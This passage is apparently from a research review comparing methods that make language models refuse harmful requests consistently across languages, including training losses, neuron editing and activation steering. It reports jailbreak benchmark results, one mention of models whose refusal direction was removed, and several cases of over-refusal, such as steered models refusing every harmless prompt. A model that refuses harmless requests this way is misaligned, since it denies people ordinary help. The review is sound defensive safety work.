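The method takes the hidden state of each translation's last token, passes it through a small learned projection, and scales the result to length 1. These vectors become the columns of a matrix with one column per language. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, which measure how much of the columns lies along each of m perpendicular directions. If every column lies on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The consistency loss for one prompt is

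L_cons = −log[exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the loss favours the largest value. The full loss is L_English + λL_cons, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The researchers trained on ten languages, then tested Qwen2.5 7B on MultiJail, which includes five others. These are the unsafe response rates.

| Language | In training? | Before | English DPO | DPO with consistency |
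|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 10.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Bengali | Yes | 33.0% | 17.8% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Yes | 30.8% | 25.1% | 0.6% |
| Korean | No | 5.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Italian | No | 9.5% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Thai | No | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Javanese | No | 10.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

The method clearly works on this test, but the unseen languages were an easy check of transfer. The model was already much safer in them than in Bengali or Swahili, and English DPO alone more than halved their average rate of unsafe responses.

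On the researchers' other test, the share of safe Swahili answers rose from 6.1% to 92.8%. Part of this gain may come from the answers becoming more coherent. When Bu and colleagues trained the same model with MPO, only 4.4% of its Swahili answers counted as safe on that test, yet only 0.3% counted as unsafe on MultiJail. The most likely explanation is that most of the answers were unintelligible, and the test with the 4.4% result did not count those as safe.

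The main results don't include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would also look perfectly safe and consistent. The consistency loss gives some cause for concern because it pulls translations of one prompt together without pushing different prompts apart. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes the language gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and a consistency loss doesn't directly improve that separation.

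Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7% in Qwen but rose from 49.3% to 54.6% in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen, aligning the final layer gave high safety but reduced multilingual knowledge, while aligning middle layers gave a better balance between the two. Both safety tests used prompts translated from English.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, need no prepared answers at all. They use two copies of one model. The student sees only the prompt in, say, Bengali. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then makes the student's probabilities for each next token match the teacher's:

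L = average over tokens of w · Σ p_student log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight w is larger where the teacher puts most of its probability on one token and the student gives that token a low probability. This concentrates training on the tokens that determine whether an answer is a refusal. The answers can come from the student ("on-policy") or the teacher ("off-policy").

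Qin and colleagues used XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows MultiJail failure rates for Llama 3 8B with the on-policy version and with MPO, which they ran themselves. They counted invalid answers as failures.

| Language | In training? | Before | MPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
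| Italian | No | 22.5% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Vietnamese | No | 13.7% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Thai | No | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 14.9% | 4.1% |

This is a harder test of transfer than Bu and colleagues' because Swahili and Javanese were the model's two worst languages and neither was in the training data. The method did less for Qwen3 8B, whose Swahili failure rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% with the off-policy version. Safety training had not taught the model to write Swahili, so 57.1 points of the remaining failures were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe ones.

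Llama retained its general ability, with accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test unchanged at 48.2%. But when the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and reasoning instruction, accuracy fell to 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Like the consistency study, the main evaluation uses prompts translated from English and does not report how often the model refuses harmless ones.

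### How the losses can copy English mistakes

Suppose a user asks how to open a bank account with a forged identity card, and the model refuses in English but usually helps in Swahili. The starting losses below use invented numbers, with β and τ set to 1.

| Method | Before training | Training moves it towards | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Swahili refusal token has a probability of 30% | 100% | 1.20 |
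| DPO | Swahili preference is the same as in the starting model | A stronger preference for the safe answer | 0.69 |
| MPO | Reward gap is 0.1 in Swahili and 1.6 in English | 1.6 in Swahili | 2.25 |
| Consistency | English and Swahili vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Self-distillation | Refusal token has a probability of 30% for the student and 95% for the teacher | 95% | 1.50 |

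The supervised and self-distillation figures cover only the first token of the answer. The self-distillation figure also treats the choice as either refusal or compliance, with w set to 1. The consistency loss uses only the two languages and falls to 0.22 when the vectors align.

MPO, consistency training and self-distillation all use English as a reference, so they help only where the English behaviour is right. Suppose the English model prefers the harmful answer to another prompt, with a reward gap of −0.5, while the Swahili gap is 0.3. MPO's loss is then 0.64, and training reduces it by making the Swahili answer worse. Self-distillation also makes the Swahili answer worse if the teacher complies after reasoning in English. The consistency loss doesn't copy answers directly, but if the English model refuses "How do I kill a frozen computer program?", a Swahili version with the same representation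 may also be refused, even if its wording contains nothing violent.

These are practical risks, since several models in earlier tests were least safe in English. Developers can choose another reference language, but when Qin and colleagues tried Chinese for Qwen3 8B, the off-policy failure rate was slightly higher than with English (10.7% against 9.9%).

Changing the reference does not solve the problem of local harms. If only Swahili speakers recognise an insult and its English translation sounds neutral, all three methods treat the prompt as neutral. Supervised training and DPO can avoid this if Swahili speakers write or label the examples, but translated English labels repeat the mistake.

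### Refusal training in twelve European languages

Training on a related language may be better than training on English alone. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts that models generated separately in 12 European languages. Each prompt has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one.

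The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the refusal direction, then used DPO to restore refusals. The table gives average unsafe response rates for six higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), then for six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Training languages | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
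|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| All 12 | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |
| Six higher-resource | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| English only | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| All except English | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |

Training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates in the 70B model, where English-only training left Slovenian at 19.8%. The paper reports the same result for the 8B model, but training on all 12 gave that model the highest average of the four conditions, so the 8B results do not support the claim that English alone is insufficient. The starting models had also previously had safety training, and restoring refusals in a language may be easier than teaching them for the first time.

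When models are trained on one language at a time, safety carries over somewhat better between related languages. After training only in Portuguese, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of Spanish prompts but 26.1% of Latvian ones. Its unsafe rate in Polish was 3.9% after training in Czech and 33.0% after training in Latvian. But a close relative is not always the best training language. Latvian and Lithuanian are closely related, yet the unsafe rate in Lithuanian was 18.0% after training in Latvian, compared with 15.1% after German and 3.4% after English.

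English-only training also reduced the 8B model's share of answers in the user's language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model nearly always answered in the user's language. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that explicitly requiring the 8B model to reply in the user's language can make it less safe. Some of its apparent safety in Slovak may therefore depend on switching to English, and an English refusal is of limited use to someone who cannot read it.

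Knowledge scores barely changed in either model. The evaluation also covered fluency. Every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal, but the evaluation did not test whether the models refused harmless requests. The prompts are not direct translations, although the researchers accept that synthetic text may miss cultural detail.

### When a safer teacher made models less safe

Developers can also train a model to copy a stronger model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected OpenAI o1-mini's answers to the XSafety prompts, trained three smaller models to reproduce them, and tested those models on MultiJail.

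| Model | Unsafe before | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The teacher answered only 3.1% of prompts unsafely, yet every student became less safe after training on all its answers. Gemma's unsafe rate rose the most, by 16.6 points, and averaged 19.7% over repeated runs. Llama's rise was not statistically significant.

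Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing. A judge model classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary answers. Removing them made Qwen and Llama safer than they were at the start and reduced the damage to Gemma.

The filter may make models worse at responding to people in distress. XSafety includes remarks by such people, and a careful answer is often better than a refusal. A model trained only on simple refusals could learn to turn these people away. The main tests would not reveal this because they cover only translated harmful prompts and maths. Even with the filter, all three student models lost between 4 and 9 points on maths.

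Transfer to languages outside the training data also varied. In Swahili and Javanese, Llama became about 3 points safer, while Qwen gave fewer invalid answers but more unsafe ones.

### Singlish and the value of harmless examples

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) placed Singlish posts from Singaporean forums, rather than translated text, in conversational prompts and used GPT-4o to write the refusals. They then trained SEA-Lion, a Llama 3 8B model adapted for Southeast Asia, and tested it on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

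Besides supervised training and DPO, the team used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, so it can learn from harmless prompts that have a single good answer. DPO needs both a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, which the team had only for unsafe prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
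|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Supervised, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is a reduction of 83%. The model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, so at least 8.3% of its responses counted as both refusals and toxic answers. Some of these may be refusals that repeat the prompt's offensive wording.

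Toxicity and refusal of unsafe prompts are almost the same in the last three rows, so a test with only harmful prompts would have shown little difference between them. The model trained with KTO refused 1.0% of safe prompts when its training data included harmless examples and 30.6% when it did not, so the examples mattered more than the choice between KTO and DPO. General ability fell by about 3% on average. The study covers only one creole, which is close to English, and the safe and unsafe test prompts come from the same collection as the training data.

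## Methods that edit selected neurons, weights or activations

Full safety training changes weights throughout a model. If a few components transfer safe behaviour from English to other languages, developers could strengthen only those, which should take less compute and do less damage to the model's other abilities. An early example, *Soteria* (2025), edits selected attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step. Three methods from 2026 change selected neurons or their weights, while steering changes the hidden states as the model runs. All the tests used open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

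### Shared safety neurons

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons in the attention steps. They define a neuron as a single row or column of an attention weight matrix.

1. For each language, they collected 802 jailbreak prompts with safe refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers.
2. They switched off each neuron and measured how far the model's output vector moved.
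3. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on the jailbreak prompts and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. The rest are the language's safety neurons.
4. The safety neurons that a language has in common with English are its shared safety neurons.

They then trained the model on the 802 English prompts and refusals and their translations. They updated all the English safety neurons, including those not shared, hoping that other languages would come to use more of them.

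On MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge, the average unsafe response rate across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali fell from 29.4% to 3.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.2% to 2.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3 8B's average across seven languages fell from 19.9% to 8.8%. Llama's Bengali rate fell from 65.7% to 6.0%, or to between 12.8% and 15.2% without Bengali in the training data, though two of the paper's tables list these last figures under different tests.

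The number of trained weights seems too high. More than 90% of the top neurons for jailbreak prompts were also top neurons for ordinary prompts, so step 3 should leave less than 0.3% of the attention neurons. Yet the training updated 0.51–0.57% of all the model's parameters, so it may have included neurons that ordinary tasks also use. Accuracy in maths and general knowledge hardly changed, but the only evidence on harmless requests is a few examples.

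### Shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that refusal depends on neurons in successive layers working together. They first found safety neurons in the feed-forward steps, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a refusal. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers in two ways:

- **Co-activation:** the two neurons tend to be active on the same harmful prompts, and this association is stronger than on harmless prompts.
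- **Propagation:** setting the first neuron to its average value for harmless prompts changes the second neuron more than the same change to random neurons does.

The linked neurons form a language's safety pathway. Training again used translated prompts and refusals, and updated only the English pathway, which contains 0.46–0.71% of the parameters.

On MultiJail, the reported rates for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.52% to 10.79% in Bengali and from 37.78% to 5.71% in Swahili. For Gemma 2 9B, they fell from 20.32% to 4.13% in Bengali and from 14.60% to 2.86% in Swahili. The next table gives Miao and colleagues' comparison for Llama, which includes the neuron method and MPO, the training method that matches the English reward gap.

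| Language | Before | MPO | Safety neurons | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 10.8% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| **Average** | 34.9% | 6.2% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

The pathway method's advantage over the neuron method is only about 11 answers out of 1,575, and it depends on the neuron method's Bengali rate, which is 10.03% in this table but 6.03% in Zhang and colleagues' own paper. The neuron method's English, Chinese and Korean rates are the same in both. With the lower Bengali rate, its average would be 4.5%, so the table doesn't show that either method is better.

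The starting rates and MPO's rates match those in the original MPO paper, which counted both unsafe and irrelevant answers as failures. If Miao and colleagues counted only unsafe answers for their own method, the table exaggerates its benefit. The judge's verdicts are also less certain in low-resource languages. GPT-4o and a guard model agreed on 97% of answers in English but only 67% in Bengali and 65% in Swahili.

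Qwen3 8B's final average on MultiJail is 8.3% in two tables, although they supposedly cover different sets of languages. The starting rate is 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in the other.

The pathway links seem to matter in Qwen. Training all 7,050 safety neurons left an unsafe rate of 23.7%, while training the 5,038 on the pathway left 8.3%. However, training only the 4,773 neurons with co-activation links left 23.5%. Such a large effect from the other 265 neurons would be surprising, so repeated training runs are needed to rule out chance.

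On XSTest, an English test of over-refusal, refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. There was no equivalent test in Bengali or Swahili.

### Sparse weight editing

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a change to the weights directly, without any training. They select feed-forward neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, then look for a small change ΔW to those neurons' input weights W that minimises

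‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm holds the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, and X_safe holds their inputs for harmless prompts. D is the gap between the neurons' responses to harmful English prompts and their responses to the translations. The first term narrows this gap, the second limits changes to the responses to harmless prompts, and the third keeps ΔW small. The coefficients γ and λ set the balance between the terms. The method also limits the complexity (rank) of ΔW to reduce the risk of fitting noise.

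In an invented example, a neuron outputs a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights (0.5, 0). A harmful Bengali prompt has inputs (1, 1) and a harmless one has (1, 0), so the neuron outputs 0.5 for both. It outputs 2 for the same harmful prompt in English. The smallest weight change that raises the harmful Bengali output to 2 adds 0.75 to each weight, but this also raises the harmless output to 1.25. Adding 1.5 to only the second weight achieves the same increase and leaves the harmless output at 0.5, so a term that penalises changes to harmless outputs favours this edit. If the harmless prompt also had inputs (1, 1), no change to the weights could separate the two prompts.

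The method needs harmful and harmless prompts in each language but no written refusals. Liang and colleagues calculated the edit using English prompts machine-translated into seven languages. They then tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 313 other translated prompts. They call the test "zero-shot" because the prompts were new, although the languages were the same ones used to calculate the edit. The guard model Qwen3Guard classified the answers. The table gives unsafe response rates for the larger Llama model and the largest Qwen model.

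| Model and language | Before | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, average of eight | 11.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 35.1% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 12.5% | 14.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of eight | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 31.3% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hebrew | 15.3% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 3.5% |

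On average, the edit alone did better than MPO in both Llama models and worse in all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the best average result in every model, so the edit may be most useful as an addition to training. Both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew after the edit alone.

In the ablations on Llama 3.2 1B, the edit reduced the average unsafe rate from 28.3% to 17.5%. Choosing the neurons by a different method reduced it to 14.9%. Removing the protection for harmless prompts left the unsafe rate almost unchanged, at 17.3%, but cut maths accuracy from 18.4% to 11.0%. There was no comparison with random neurons and no measurement of refusals of harmless requests. These results cannot be compared directly with those of the neuron and pathway methods, which used other models, prompts and judges.

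### Whether shared neurons cause transfer

The neuron and pathway studies both disabled the components they had found. On MultiJail, disabling each language's safety neurons raised Llama's unsafe rate from 31.5% to 67.5%, while disabling random neurons raised it to 34.3%. In the languages other than English, disabling only the shared neurons raised the rate much less, from 35.1% to 40.7%, compared with 36.5% for random neurons. Disabling the shared pathways raised the rate from 43.9% to 53.7% in Llama and to 79.0% in Qwen3 8B.

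These experiments show that the models use the shared components when they refuse, but not that safety transferred from English to the other languages through those components. A neuron might matter in both English and Bengali because it matters for many kinds of answer.

Random neurons are a weak control because most have little effect on anything. Miao and colleagues also disabled safety neurons of similar importance that were not on a pathway. This had almost no effect on MultiJail results, while disabling the pathway neurons raised Qwen's unsafe rate by 36.4 points. This is good evidence that the pathway neurons matter, but it does not test whether it matters that they are shared with English.

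*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of disabling shared grammar neurons with the effect of disabling equal numbers of unshared and random ones. This control is closer to what is needed, but a safety study should also match the shared and unshared neurons for importance.

Testing whether safety transfers from one language to another requires training. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same English safety data, updating only the safety neurons that English shares with Bengali in the first copy, only unshared English safety neurons in the second, and only random neurons in the third. If safety transfers through shared neurons, Bengali safety should improve most in the first copy, even when all three are equally safe in English. Both studies instead trained shared and unshared English neurons together, and their main results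 also used translated examples.

Both studies compared their chosen neurons with random ones, using the same training data. The table gives average unsafe rates on MultiJail. The studies averaged over different languages, so figures are comparable only within each half of the table.

| Model | Neuron study: before | Random neurons | Safety neurons | Pathway study: before | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
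|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

In Llama, training random neurons produced 63% of the reduction in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who call the gains from random neurons marginal, and 85% in the pathway study. The training data therefore explains most of Llama's improvement. In Qwen, training random neurons produced almost no reduction, so the choice of neurons seems to matter much more there.

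Strengthening English safety neurons by training on English examples alone does not reliably make other languages safer. In Qwen, the unsafe rate after this training was 21.7% in the neuron study and 23.4% in the pathway study, far higher than after training on translated examples. In Gemma, the unsafe rate rose from 10.9% to 23.5% in the neuron study but fell from 12.3% to 3.9% in the pathway study.

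Research outside safety gives another reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that knowing where a model appears to store a fact explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues found that training neurons associated with particular languages gave results similar to training random neurons. But they also trained the attention layers, which could have hidden a difference.

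The chosen neurons may also depend on the prompts used to find them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) proposes repeating the search with different safety datasets, removing the components that ordinary tasks also use, and measuring how much the remaining sets overlap. Low overlap would suggest that each search found features of its dataset rather than a general safety mechanism.

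### Steering while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights unchanged. While the model processes a prompt, the system adds a multiple of the refusal direction r to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + λr

Steering may help less in a poorly represented language because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. In the earlier invented example, the model refuses when a prompt's score is above 4. Suppose steering adds 3.5 to every score. In language B, where the two groups are well separated but score too low, the model now refuses all three harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. In language A, where the groups overlap, it refuses all three harmful prompts and two of the three harmless ones.

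The right steering strength is also hard to choose. Low-resource languages needed stronger steering in Aziz and colleagues' tests, but *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that directions from high-resource languages can be too large for the more compact representations of low-resource ones, and can make the output collapse. That study tested sentiment steering, but the same limit could apply to refusal.

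Steering every prompt can cause severe over-refusal. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, steering raised Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful Igala prompts from 16% to 97%, but the model also refused every harmless prompt. The abstract reports harmless-prompt refusals below 8% for Mistral and Qwen, but the appendix shows Qwen2.5 7B refusing 50% of harmless Hausa prompts at the setting that raised its refusals of harmful ones from 4% to 55%. Many of the smaller models' responses counted as refusals were statements that they were unsure of the language.

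Aziz and colleagues reduced this problem by steering conditionally. A small classifier predicts from the hidden state whether the prompt is harmful. The system adds the harmfulness direction if the prompt is classified as harmful and removes it otherwise. The classifier is trained on data from high-resource languages and on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The table compares this method with two existing steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, adapted to use the same data. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused, averaged over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

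| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% / 5.9% | 28.8% / 13.5% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Conditional steering by Aziz and colleagues | 48.0% / 6.5% | 62.7% / 20.2% | 90.8% / 11.3% |
| CAST | 52.5% / 30.0% | 28.9% / 13.6% | 74.2% / 11.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.8% / 87.5% | 34.2% / 22.9% | 55.7% / 47.9% |

AdaSteer made Llama refuse harmful prompts at a very high rate, but the model refused harmless ones almost as often. Conditional steering was far more selective, though Llama refused only about half of the harmful prompts. Without examples from the target language, conditional steering made Llama refuse fewer harmful prompts than it did with no steering.

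The remaining failures have different causes in the two models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so a better classifier could help. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier caught but the model didn't refuse, even with the direction added.

### Local harms and later training

None of these studies tested its edited or steered models on culturally adapted prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose strict translations to isolate the effect of language and focused on harms that most cultures recognise, such as making weapons. They acknowledge that relying on English neurons could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures.

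Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier on the Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, was 0.90 in Gemma and 0.71 in Llama, where guessing would give 0.5. They did not test whether steering then produced the right answers.

None of the studies fine-tuned a protected model further either, although training on harmless data can change how often a model refuses. If safety depends on a small set of neurons, later training might damage it easily. Developers could try to prevent this by freezing those neurons, but the model may also need some of them to learn the new task. A direct test would fine-tune an edited model and a conventionally safety-trained one on the same harmless data, then compare their refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in each language.
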